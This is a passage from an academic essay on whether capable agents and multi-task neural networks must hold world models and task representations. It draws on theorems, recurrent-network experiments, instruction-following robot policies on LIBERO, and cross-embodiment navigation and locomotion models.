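3. The regulator doesn't know which game is coming when it writes the summary, so the summary has to distinguish these two observations.
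4. M therefore has exactly one value for each different set of probabilities that an observation can give for S.

A set of games is "rich enough" if step 2 holds for every such pair of observations. M is then a model in an ordinary sense, because it records what the regulator's observations indicate about the system.

A small example has two states and two games. A route-finding agent works in a town with two bridges, only one of which is open each day. Each morning the agent gets one look at a notice naming the open bridge. Later a passenger asks to go to either the library, on the near side of the river, or the station, on the far side.

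| Destination | Best route if the north bridge is open | Best route if the south bridge is open |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Riverside road | Riverside road |
| Station | North bridge | South bridge |

If every passenger wants the library, the agent can forget the notice and still always go the right way. If some want the station, an agent that forgets the notice will sometimes go the wrong way. When both destinations are equally likely and each bridge is equally likely to be open, it is right on all the library trips but only half of the station trips, or 75 per cent of the time. An agent that remembers the notice is always right, so an optimal agent has to store one bit, which records the open bridge.

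The agent would have had to store the same bit for the station alone. Adding a game makes a difference only if it depends on something that the others don't. Suppose that some notices make it 90 per cent likely that the north bridge is open, and others 60 per cent. The north bridge is the better route to the station after either kind of notice, so the agent can treat them alike. But if some passengers could also take a ferry that gets across 80 per cent of the time, the ferry would be better than the bridge after a 60 per cent notice and worse after a 90 per cent one. The agent would then have to remember which kind of notice it saw.

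Wentworth's conditions are hard to meet. Few trained networks play optimally, and a network with spare memory could store the whole notice. The theorem does not apply to the lane-keeping network of Bojarski and colleagues, which processes one image at a time and keeps no information from one image to the next.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A more recent theorem requires neither optimal play nor economical memory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. Each of these is the probability P that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Their Theorem 1 makes three main assumptions:

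- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- The agent receives a goal as an input, and is reasonably good at achieving many different goals.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also consist of alternatives joined by "or". The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If δ is 0.04, the agent must achieve every goal of depth up to n at least 96 per cent as often as the best possible agent would. For a goal that the best possible agent would achieve half the time, that means at least 48 per cent of the time.

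Under these assumptions, the agent's choices are enough to estimate every transition probability, with

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.04, this gives

n = 2: √[ 0.5 / (1 × 0.96) ] ≈ 0.72

n = 101: √[ 0.5 / (100 × 0.96) ] ≈ 0.07

The first figure is useless, because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5, but the second is fairly informative. Agents that succeed at deeper goals must therefore have more accurate information about their environment, though their relative error on very rare events can still be large.

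The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose someone wants to know how likely a car is to skid when it brakes on a certain bend. They could give the agent this goal: either brake now, and then skid at most k times in 50 attempts at braking on the bend, or accelerate now, and then skid more than k times in 50 attempts. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative, and a competent agent will choose the likelier one. Each attempt has two sub-goals: getting to the bend and braking there, and then either skidding or not. So 50 attempts plus the opening action give the goal a depth of 101.

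The experimenter repeats the question with k running from 0 to 50. The agent chooses "more than k" when k is low and switches to "at most k" at some higher value. If the true probability is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.04, the switch has to come at k = 25. The estimate is then 25/50, which equals the true probability, so the actual error can be much smaller than the bound. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at this family of questions, not at every goal of the same depth.

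Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 when the goals had a maximum depth of 10, and 0.034 at a maximum depth of 50. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked. However, the team had built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it, so the experiment tests the extraction method more than the claim that capable agents must have world models.

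### Short horizons and single goals

Theorem 2 covers what Richens and colleagues call myopic agents, which pursue only immediate outcomes. Each goal is a set of states, and the agent succeeds if its first action leads directly to one of them. The theorem shows that even an optimal myopic agent need not have a world model, and that no one can derive useful limits on the transition probabilities from its choices.

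The reason is that a myopic agent needs to know which action has the best chance of success, but not how good that chance is. Suppose that braking, accelerating and coasting are all equally likely to cause a skid. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probability of a skid. An observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot rule out a case like this.

In this framework, an agent needs a world model only if its goals are varied and also take several steps. Variety alone is not enough. For example, an environment with 20 states has 2²⁰, or more than a million, sets of states that could serve as immediate goals, and an agent could respond perfectly to all of them without a world model.

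Neither theorem applies to an agent with a single long-range goal. Suppose that the car agent only receives the question with k = 20, and always chooses "more than 20". We can infer from this that the probability of a skid is probably at least 0.4, but not whether it is 0.5 or 0.9. An engineer could build the correct first action into such an agent, much as Lantz's card has the correct blackjack moves printed on it. We could find out what the agent lacked only by asking it the question with other values of k.

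An agent with one goal may still have a world model. Driving across a city is one goal, but it takes a car through many different situations, and general facts about roads might well be easier for a learning algorithm to store than a separate response for each situation. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned from a single kind of reward and still represented its future moves. The theorems don't establish what training on one long task will produce.

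### Random choices and hidden states

Two extensions from 2026 weaken the assumptions of Theorem 1. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two halves of every either-or goal would do at least half as well as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker than in Theorem 1. In the skidding example, with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.04, the bound on the error rises from about 0.07 to about 0.12.

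Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. In the original proof, every order in which skids can occur is a separate alternative, and there are about 126 trillion ways to skid exactly 25 times in 50 attempts. Cifuentes's proof uses goals with only two alternatives, such as skidding three times in a row or avoiding a skid 50 times in a row.

Cifuentes also extends the result for randomising agents to environments where the agent can't see the full state. The result applies even if every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to the true states. After its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, so all it needs to know is which alternative is more likely. It can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, an optimal agent might not need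 to know the transition probabilities at all.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this oddity by asking agents to bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. It also requires good performance only on average, and lets agents choose at random. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent can't do well on both unless its memory distinguishes them. Bets at even odds show only whether the agent thinks an event is more likely than not. To find the probability the agent assigns, an experimenter has to offer it a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning, much as the ferry made it necessary to distinguish a 60 per cent chance from a 90 per cent one.

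### A world model is not a task representation

A transition probability doesn't depend on the goal. The chance of skidding on a bend is the same whether the car is going to the library or the station. But a task representation has to differ with the task, so an agent could represent transition probabilities without representing its task, or the reverse.

The myopic agent shows that task discrimination doesn't require a world model. It can tell more than a million goals apart and respond correctly to each without knowing the probability of anything. Conversely, a route-finding agent could plan every journey on a complete map but have the station permanently built in as its destination. It would have a detailed world model, but no internal state that differed between going to the station and going anywhere else.

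Theorem 1 therefore supports the contrast view only in part. It confirms that an agent with many goals may have to hold information that an agent with one goal could do without, but this information is about the world, not about what the agent is doing. The agents in the theorem do have a task representation, since they receive the goal as an input and have to let it affect their actions. However, this representation is part of the set-up, and the proof does not show that success requires it.

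Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains the information needed for a world model. They don't prove that the agent uses this information for planning, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. An outside observer extracts the model, just as an observer attributes beliefs in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues. A world model would be useful for task awareness, because the car on the transporter lorry needs some expectation of what steering normally does before it can detect that its steering has stopped working. But the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't guarantee that an agent can compare what it expects with what happens.

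Nayebi comes closest to proving that success can require a task representation. In one result, an agent's situation switches between hidden "regimes". If two regimes can look the same but call for opposite, confident bets on the same question, an agent that does well on average must distinguish them in its memory.

The regimes could be tasks. Suppose that an instructor wants a car either to drive on or to park, says which at the start, and later shows a green light if the car has done the right thing. Halfway down the street, the camera image is the same in both cases. The agent has to bet on whether pulling in to the kerb will produce a green light, and the probability is 0.8 if the task is parking and 0.2 if it is driving. An agent that has forgotten the instruction must bet the same way in both cases, so in one of them its chance of winning is 0.2 instead of 0.8. The shortfall is 75 per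 cent in that case and 37.5 per cent averaged over the two. To do better, the agent has to remember and use something that differs between driving and parking, so success in this example requires a task representation.

The requirement doesn't apply if the instruction stays on the dashboard throughout, because the agent can read the task from its current input. It also doesn't apply if the instructor only ever wants driving. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals don't depend on.

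## What networks trained on many tasks hold inside

Theorems can establish what a successful agent must hold, but it takes experiments to find out what trained networks hold in practice. In 2019 the neuroscientist Guangyu Robert Yang and his colleagues trained a single recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to laboratory animals. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself from one moment to the next, so it can store earlier inputs. In most of the tasks, the network received stimuli at positions around a circle and had to respond in some direction. In Go it had to respond towards the stimulus, and in Anti it had to respond in the opposite direction. Delayed versions of both tasks required it to retain the stimulus before responding.

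The task signal has 20 inputs, one per task, and only the current task's input is on. The network needs this signal because a stimulus on the left requires a leftward response in the Go task and a rightward one in the Anti task.

### Specialised units

To find out whether different tasks used different units, Yang's team measured how much each unit's activity varied from one stimulus to another within a task. For any two tasks A and B, they then calculated

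specialisation = (variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that a unit's activity has a variance of 0.09 in Anti and 0.01 in a comparison task, where the network reports the stronger of two stimuli. Its specialisation is (0.09 − 0.01) / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.8, so it responds to stimuli mainly during Anti. A unit that varied equally in both tasks would score 0.

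The units formed about 15 clusters, each active in a particular subset of tasks. Most clusters seemed to correspond to a step that several tasks share. For example, one cluster was active in comparison tasks whether the two stimuli appeared at the same time or with a delay between them.

The measure doesn't show by itself that the network represents its task. A unit that was always fully on in Anti and always off in the comparison task would identify the task perfectly. But its activity wouldn't vary within either task, so both variances would be zero and its specialisation would be undefined.

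Better evidence comes from two tasks in which the network sees two kinds of stimulus, such as motion and colour, and has to judge one while ignoring the other. One group of units handled the first kind and another group handled the second. Switching off the first group left the network unable to judge the first kind while ignoring the second, but did not affect its other tasks. The network chose between the groups through connections that let the signal for judging the second kind suppress the first group. The network therefore shows task discrimination.

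### Modularity without specialised units

Whether clusters form depends heavily on the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its activity. Softplus gives activity that is never negative and has no upper limit, while tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. Yang's team trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80 per cent of those with softplus or a similar function formed more than five clusters, but about 80 per cent of those with tanh or a similar function formed only two, the minimum their method could return.

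In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained new networks on 11 of the tasks. Their softplus and tanh networks both reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on every task. For Anti and the comparison task, 74 per cent of units in the softplus networks were specialised, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. The specialisation figures cover only this pair, which the team chose because the two tasks have little in common.

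Saha and colleagues argue that tanh networks could still be modular, meaning that they could have separate parts for separate jobs. Suppose that Anti depends on the sum of two units' activities and the comparison task depends on the difference between them. Both units are active in both tasks, and switching off either one damages performance on both tasks. But if an experimenter subtracts the average of the two activities from each, the sum becomes zero and the difference stays the same, which would disable Anti without affecting the comparison task.

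The team searched the trained networks for combinations of units like these, removed them, and measured the effect on accuracy. One removal is meant to lower accuracy on Anti, and the other on the comparison task. The score is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if that is negative. For example, if one removal lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on Anti and 10 on the comparison task, and the other lowers it by 50 on the comparison task and 5 on Anti, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

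| What the team removed | Score in softplus networks | Score in tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of specialised units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Combinations of units, at right angles to each other | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Combinations of units, at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks therefore keep the two tasks partly separate, although no set of units belongs to either task. The separation is far from complete, since the score could be as high as 1. The team ran control experiments to check whether such a flexible search had created the separation itself, and concluded that the structure was already there.

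Failing to find a unit dedicated to driving in a network that drives and walks would be weak evidence that the network doesn't distinguish the two tasks.

### Shared computations and combined signals

If tasks share steps, a network can learn each step once and reuse it. In 2024, Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo studied this in recurrent networks trained on a similar set of tasks. They called the reusable pieces "dynamical motifs", which are patterns in how activity changes over time. For example, the networks used the same ring of stable states for different tasks that required remembering a direction, with one position on the ring for each direction. The researchers also suspected that these structures need not correspond to individual units, and Saha and colleagues regard their own results as confirming this.

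A shared motif doesn't distinguish between the tasks that use it. The ring stores "left" the same way whether the network will later respond left or right. The difference between the tasks has to come from whatever selects and connects the motifs, which in these networks is the task signal.

Yang's team showed that the signals themselves have something like parts. They switched off the input for Delayed Anti and gave the network this combination instead:

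Anti + Delayed Go − Go

Subtracting Go from Delayed Go leaves roughly "wait before responding", and adding Anti gives "wait, then respond the opposite way". The network performed Delayed Anti well with this combination but failed without the subtraction. A similar formula worked for one of the comparison tasks but not for tasks about whether two stimuli match.

This recalls Evans's generality constraint, which holds that someone who has grasped part of a thought can use it in new combinations. But the network had already been trained on Delayed Anti with its usual signal, and the researchers worked out the formula. In a more demanding experiment with tasks new to the network, one that had learned Go, Delayed Go and Anti could learn Delayed Anti by changing only the connections from the task inputs. It already had the necessary steps and only had to learn how to use them.

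### Several questions about the same situation

A network can also perform many tasks at once. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, consider a network that answers several yes-or-no questions about one situation. The situation consists of D hidden quantities, and the network receives noisy measurements of them in a scrambled form. Each question asks which side of some boundary the situation is on. Their theorem has three main conditions:

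- The network gives the correct probability for every answer, given its measurements.
- There are at least D questions, and their boundaries face in enough different directions to cover all D quantities.
- The measurements contain some noise.

The network's internal state must then contain the best available estimate of all D quantities. If its output function has the usual S shape, a linear function of the activations closely approximates this estimate. The paper calls such a representation abstract. When there are many more questions than quantities, the directions that encode different quantities also end up at right angles.

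A network that gives correct probabilities for whether a distance exceeds a boundary must hold the distance in some form, because anyone can recover it from the network's answer. Suppose a car's network estimates its distance from the kerb and from the car in front, each with a standard error of one metre. If it gives a probability of 84 per cent that the kerb is more than two metres away, its best estimate must be three metres, because 84 per cent is the probability for a boundary one standard error below the estimate. If it gives a probability of 16 per cent that the car in front is more than 20 metres away, its best estimate must be 19 metres. Without noise, each answer would be a definite yes or no, and would show only which side of the boundary the distance was on.

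In experiments with two hidden quantities, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear formula to a trained network's activations in three quarters of the possible situations and tested it on the remaining quarter. The formula explained 96 per cent of the variation in that quarter, almost as much as in familiar situations. With more quantities, networks did badly when there were fewer questions than quantities. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, did well once there were as many questions as quantities, but recurrent networks often needed more.

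The theorem shows, in a precise sense, that variety in training improves what a network represents. But the network's abstract representation is of the state of the world, as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and not of the task. The network answers every question every time, so the combination of questions never changes. By the zero-information argument, its activations therefore carry no information about which task it is doing, however many questions there are.

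### Networks that are told and networks that infer

When a network receives a task signal, we learn little from finding the task in its activations. A layer that only copied the signal would get a perfect score on the measure that Nam and colleagues use. Even an untrained network with random weights would usually pass along enough of the signal for a probe to identify the task. It is more informative to study how the rest of the network uses the signal.

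In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues examined a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a particular species, such as a crab or an octopus. For each species, which has its own input to the network, they kept the weights fixed and searched for the smallest subset that still gave nearly the same estimates of future reward. Of the weights in at least one subset, 98.2 per cent were in every subset and about 1.5 per cent were specific to one species. About 85 per cent of the specific weights were attached to the species inputs. A simpler network that collected coloured objects in a grid gave similar figures.

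This looks like a system with one general skill and a small switch for its target, though there are two reasons for caution. The underwater network hadn't learned its tasks well and performed about equally on all of them, so there may have been little specialisation to find. The method also made it almost inevitable that the crab subset would leave out the weights from the octopus input, because that input was always zero during the search and its weights had no effect. The subset's tendency to keep the weights from the crab input is more informative, since it suggests that those weights made some difference.

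A network without a task signal has to work out the task from experience. In 2016, teams led by Yan Duan and Jane Wang trained recurrent networks on many slot-machine problems, each with several machines that had different chances of paying out. The network wasn't told which machine was best and received only its last choice and the resulting reward. In a new problem, with its weights fixed, a trained network tries various machines and then mostly plays a good one. It does this about as efficiently as algorithms hand-designed for such problems.

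Each of these problems is a separate task, and no single input identifies it, so the network must gather the relevant information in its activations over time. Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues later compared networks like these with an ideal calculation that updates its probabilities after every reward. With a suitable translation between their internal states, the networks and the calculation could each approximately reproduce the other's behaviour.

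This is better evidence of task discrimination than a task signal read from a layer next to the input, but it isn't evidence of task awareness. A running record of which machines have paid out would be enough to play well, and the network would use that record only to choose the next machine.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

A network can also receive a task signal and make little use of it. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Its four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. The best models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

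Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the tests in seven ways, one of which was to reword the instructions. Rewording lowered the success rate of one leading model, OpenVLA-OFT, from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent, and that of another, π0, from 94.2 to 61.0 per cent. To check whether OpenVLA-OFT's smaller drop meant that it understood the new wordings, the team gave it a blank instruction, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they changed the target, for instance by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

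Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) saw much the same thing in *LIBERO-PRO* when they replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with random letters. The robot still picked up the salad dressing. When they took the bottle away, it reached for the place where the bottle usually stood.

The best explanation comes from an experiment in *LangForce* by Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026). They trained a policy on all four LIBERO suites without instructions and compared it with a policy that received them as usual. Each scene has only one task in three of the suites, but in the Goal suite the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, such as putting the bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

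| Suite | Tasks per scene | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | one | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | one | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | one | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | several | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal result is about what a policy would get by doing one of the ten tasks at random. In the other suites, the task can be identified from the scene, so the instruction is almost redundant.

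Lian and colleagues express this as a bound. If L is the instruction, A the action and V the scene, then

I(L; A | V) ≤ H(L | V)

The left side measures how much the action depends on the instruction once the scene is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the scene. The right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when a scene has ten equally likely tasks, and zero when each scene has only one task, however many tasks training includes. This applies the earlier zero-information argument to each scene separately.

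Some policies use their instructions even when they could ignore them. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a test of π0 that replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something".

The 2026 paper reports success rates of 29.2 per cent on Spatial, 43.4 on Object, 30.2 on Long and 2.2 on Goal, where the drop was again largest. Success fell sharply even where the scene determines the task, so π0 evidently responds to the wording, although an unfamiliar command may also have disrupted it. When Fei and colleagues removed the instructions for OpenVLA-OFT, they reported a marked drop only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with both later results. Differences between the models may partly explain this.

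Newer policies cope better with reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a success rate of 83.9 per cent for a recent model, ABot-M0, on the reworded instructions from LIBERO-Plus. A policy that ignored instructions altogether could also do well on many of these, so the result doesn't show that ABot-M0 uses the instructions. Its success rate of 97.6 per cent on the ordinary Goal suite is better evidence, because a policy that couldn't tell the ten tasks apart would get about 10 per cent.

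A policy that ignores instructions can also fail when scenes change. Lian and colleagues trained another policy without instructions on recordings of real robots. It fitted those recordings reasonably well but almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked different. To address this, they developed a training method that rewards actions for revealing more about the instruction than the scene does. Success in those simulated scenes rose from 55.2 per cent with ordinary instruction-based training to 66.5 per cent with the new method. More varied instructions might also help, since *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found that fewer than 2 per cent of the instructions in robot training data were linguistically unique.

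### When several tasks amount to one

If two tasks never share a situation, a policy can learn both as a single mapping from situations to good actions. It can learn to fetch the soup in the soup scene and move the bowl in the bowl scene, just as a driving network learns to steer left on left bends and right on right ones. Its activations will differ between the scenes, and a probe could use them to identify the task. But the policy is responding only to the scene, so it fails when asked for the tomato sauce in the soup scene.

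Training on several tasks is therefore not enough to make a policy distinguish between them. It needs to do so only if the same current observation can call for different actions depending on the task, as a stimulus on the left does in Go and Anti. Something else, such as an instruction or earlier rewards, must also show which task applies. When the Goal suite met these conditions, ordinary training was enough to produce a policy that used its instructions.

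This makes the contrast view more precise and narrower. A blackjack program that was also trained on gin rummy wouldn't need to represent which game it was playing if the two games always looked different on the screen. It would need to if the second game were a version of blackjack with the same cards on the table but different rules for winning.

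## What navigation, walking and driving share in one network

In the earlier examples, a network finds routes, walks or drives, one job at a time. In ordinary life, navigating is choosing where to go, while walking and driving are ways of getting there, so the three aren't alternatives of the same kind. When a woman drives to the station by the shortest route, "navigating" and "driving" are both true of her one action, much as "moving his arm" and "pumping water" are both true of what Anscombe's man does. "Walking" can't also be true of it, because walking and driving exclude each other.

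The contrast view has an odd consequence when a task never varies. Suppose a delivery robot is always on its way to some address, and makes half its trips on legs and half on wheels. Whether it is driving has an entropy of one bit, which its activity can carry, but whether it is navigating has an entropy of zero, because it always is. On a strict reading of the contrast view, the robot could know that it is driving but not that it is navigating, even though it navigates by driving. A person who knows she is driving to the station can infer that she is going somewhere. The robot could make the same inference only if it represented driving as one way of travelling, which requires representing something that driving and walking have in common.

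### From steering a van to placing a foot

Attempts to use the same kind of network for driving and walking go back to the early 1990s. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes ALVINN, which could learn to steer a converted van by watching a person drive for less than five minutes. Its networks drove on dirt tracks, paved lanes and highways, at up to 55 miles per hour. Pomerleau also applied the techniques to the SM2, a two-legged robot designed to walk along the outside of a space station. At each step the robot unscrewed one foot from its hole, swung that leg round and screwed the foot into the next hole. Its light legs bent so much that the joint angles alone could not reliably guide the foot to within the required quarter of an inch.

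The walking robot had its own network, described in Pomerleau's *Neural Network-Based Vision for Precise Control of a Walking Robot* (1994). The network took a 24 × 20 image from a camera on the foot and estimated how far the foot was from the hole in two directions. A conventional controller then moved the leg. In a test of 20 steps, the robot missed the hole once with the network and five times without it.

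The walking robot's network started from random weights and learned from about 500 images of anchor holes. It couldn't have reused a driving network's weights unchanged, because the two had different shapes. The driving network described in *ALVINN*, a set of lecture slides by Waibel, had a 30 × 32 image as input, four hidden units and 30 outputs, while the walking robot's network had five hidden units and 40 outputs. Driving and walking therefore shared a method and a style of architecture, but no trained representation.

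Pomerleau pointed out that both tasks depend on finding a known feature in an image, such as a road or the reflective ring around a hole, and using its location to correct the robot's position. But neither network had to represent this similarity. Even different kinds of road led to different internal features. Networks trained on single-lane roads mostly developed detectors for road-shaped regions, while those trained on highways developed detectors for lane markings. To cover several kinds of road, ALVINN used several networks and could choose between them by estimating how reliable each was in the current situation.

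In *Insights on Visual Representations for Embodied Navigation Tasks* (2019), Straub, Morcos and colleagues at Facebook later measured the similarity of visual representations learned on related navigation tasks. They used a statistical method that looks for matching combinations of units. Slight differences in the task had no measurable effect on the representations, and a representation learned on one task worked well for another. The representations did differ when the tasks kept agents in separate parts of the environment.

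What an agent saw therefore seems to have shaped its vision more than small changes in its task did. This gives some reason to expect navigation tasks to share a visual system, though later layers may still separate the tasks. The study didn't compare different ways of moving, since all its tasks were forms of navigation.

### One body with four tasks

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, looked at movement as well as vision. They trained a single network to control a simulated rat, whose body can move in 38 independent ways and has a small camera on its head. The rat had four tasks:

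- run along a corridor at a target speed, jumping over gaps
- collect blue orbs in a maze
- escape from a hilly, bowl-shaped region
- touch an orb with a forepaw, then touch it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100.

The network received no task signal, so it had to infer the task from its visual input. Images and sensory signals from the body went to a central layer, the core, which was trained to predict future reward. One to three policy layers then turned the core's output into movements. Activity in the core typically fluctuated over one to ten seconds, while activity in the policy layers changed within fractions of a second.

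To compare tasks, the team sorted behaviour into 50 clusters and averaged each layer's activity for every cluster. They then calculated how similar the averages were to each other, and checked whether the same pattern of similarities appeared in different tasks. If K is the table of similarities in one task and L the table in another, a standard form of the score is

score = Σ KL / √(Σ K² × Σ L²)

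where the sums run over all pairs of clusters that occur in both tasks. The activity is first centred, which means subtracting each unit's average.

Suppose a single unit's centred activity in the maze is −1 for running, 0 for jumping and 1 for turning. If it has the same values in the corridor, the score is 1. If its values there are 1, −2 and 1, so that its activity is the same for running and turning, the score is 0.

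In the trained rat, the core's activity was clearly different in all four tasks. Activity in the policy layers overlapped more, but only for some pairs of tasks. In the version with three policy layers, the last one encoded behaviour in the maze similarly to behaviour in the corridor and to behaviour in the touching task. Versions with only one policy layer showed more similarity across tasks, perhaps because a smaller network has to reuse more.

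The team also interfered with the activity directly. Holding 64 of the 128 units in the final policy layer at their average values disrupted a spinning jump that the rat used to reach the orb. When the team did something similar to the core, the rat could still do the jump but sometimes missed the orb. In another test, the team overwrote a layer's activity with a pattern recorded during spinning. Overwriting the layers closest to the motor output produced spins most reliably. Overwriting the core rarely produced a spin but occasionally produced dashes like those the rats made when searching the maze.

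Merel and colleagues conclude that the core provides a context signal that selects among movements shared by several tasks. The interventions support this, though they cover only the touching task. The division of labour was also partly built in, because the core learned only from predicting reward, with no learning signal from the policy layers. The corridor, maze, bowl and open field also look different, so the core's activity would differ between tasks even if it responded only to the surroundings, as happens in robot policies trained on only one task per scene.

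The policy layers may still carry information about the task despite their overlap, because centring removes any constant difference between two tasks. If a unit's activity is 9, 10 and 11 for three movements in the maze, and 19, 20 and 21 for the same movements in the corridor, the score is still 1, even though that unit alone would be enough to tell which task the rat was doing.

### Policies for many bodies

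Much recent work in robotics varies the body instead of the task. Dhruv Shah and colleagues trained the General Navigation Model (GNM), published in 2023, on 60 hours of recordings from six different robots. The robots share the whole network, which takes in images and proposes a path. To make this possible, the team represented every path as waypoints scaled by the robot's top speed, and left each robot's own controller to follow them. No input identifies the robot, but the network receives a short sequence of recent images, which can reveal how the robot moves. GNM did better than policies trained on any single robot's recordings, and it also worked on new robots, including a small drone.

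CityWalker, by Xinhao Liu and colleagues (2025), applies a similar idea to about 2,000 hours of web videos of people walking and driving through cities. The videos have no recorded actions, so the team estimated them from the camera's movement. One network learns from both kinds of video, as if walking and driving were the same task of moving a camera towards a target. The team then adapted the network to a four-legged robot using a much smaller set of recordings made by remote control. They reported that larger and more varied training data improved navigation.

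CrossFormer, by Ria Doshi and colleagues (2024), covers a wider range of actions. Its training data contain 900,000 recorded trajectories from 20 kinds of robot, including robot arms, wheeled robots and quadrupeds. A shared transformer processes the observations, and four separate output parts convert the result into actions. One produces waypoints for navigation and another joint positions for a walking quadruped, so navigation and walking share most of the network but use different output parts. The engineer indicates the type of body by choosing the output part. CrossFormer roughly matched networks trained for one robot at a time, but the team said they had not yet seen training on one type of body significantly improve performance on another.

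The Embodied Navigation Foundation Model, by Jiazhao Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses one network for driving and other kinds of navigation. The network learned from eight million samples from quadrupeds, drones, wheeled robots and vehicles, with tasks that included following instructions, searching for objects, tracking targets and driving. Extra inputs identify each image's camera view and time. These describe the camera arrangement, which is only part of what distinguishes a car from a quadruped, so the network has to infer the rest from the images or the instruction. It performed at or near the best published level on several benchmarks without separate fine-tuning for each. That result alone doesn't show how much the driving data improved quadruped navigation, or how much the quadruped data improved driving.

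The clearest evidence that training on many bodies helps comes from walking. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a policy for 1,012 simulated robots (348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert policy for each robot, then trained one policy to copy the experts. This policy receives a description of every joint, including its fixed mechanical properties. It uses these descriptions both to combine the joints' readings and to turn the result into a command for each joint.

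The researchers kept a fifth of the robots for testing. Within each type, training on all the available robots instead of 5 per cent of them could double the reward on unseen robots. The benefit levelled off at about 100 robots for quadrupeds and hexapods but kept growing for humanoids. The final policy also controlled a real quadruped and a real humanoid without further training. The quadruped walked with a stable limp when the researchers reduced the range of one knee by 20 per cent.

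### A shared predictor with separate action generators

A newer design separates what different bodies should share from what they should not. Tian, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *DR-VLA*, start from the assumption that a street scene changes in much the same way whether a person, a robot or a car is moving through it. What differs is how each of them sees the scene and acts in it. They therefore divide the policy into two parts:

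predicted scene = Ψ(images, instruction)

action = π(images, instruction, robot's own state, predicted scene)

The predictor, Ψ, is meant to be shared by all bodies, while each body has its own action generator, π. The instruction specifies only where to go, such as down the left branch of a path. The system has to infer from the scene when to stop or give way.

The predictor learns to forecast a simplified description of future frames. Existing vision models mark objects such as pedestrians and vehicles in each frame and estimate relative distances from the camera, and an encoder compresses this information into a short code. The encoder never receives the original colours or textures, which reduces the difference between videos from a person's head camera and from a robot's low fisheye cameras. Leaving out absolute distances also reduces the effect of camera height.

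The predictor first learned from 10,000 hours of first-person web video of people walking, cycling and travelling in other ways. The team then added an action generator and trained the whole system on 2,000 clips, about 17 hours in total, of people steering a delivery robot by remote control.

The main score runs from 0 to 1 and rates the path the system proposes for the next second. It is zero if the path would hit a person, and otherwise depends on things such as progress, clearance and whether the path follows the instruction. The test replays recordings, so the people in them can't react to the robot.

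| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.884 |
| Without web video | 0.823 |
| Without scene prediction | 0.841 |
| Predicting codes meant for reconstructing images | 0.845 |
| With web video but only 500 robot clips | 0.829 |

The full system beat all eight other policies in the test. The best of those scored 0.843 and also beat the version of the new system without web video, so the new system's lead depended on the videos. Training on 500 robot clips with web video gave about the same score as 2,000 without it, though the predicted positions were slightly less accurate. Predicting image codes was hardly better than predicting nothing, which suggests that videos of people help by showing how the layout of a scene changes, rather than how it looks.

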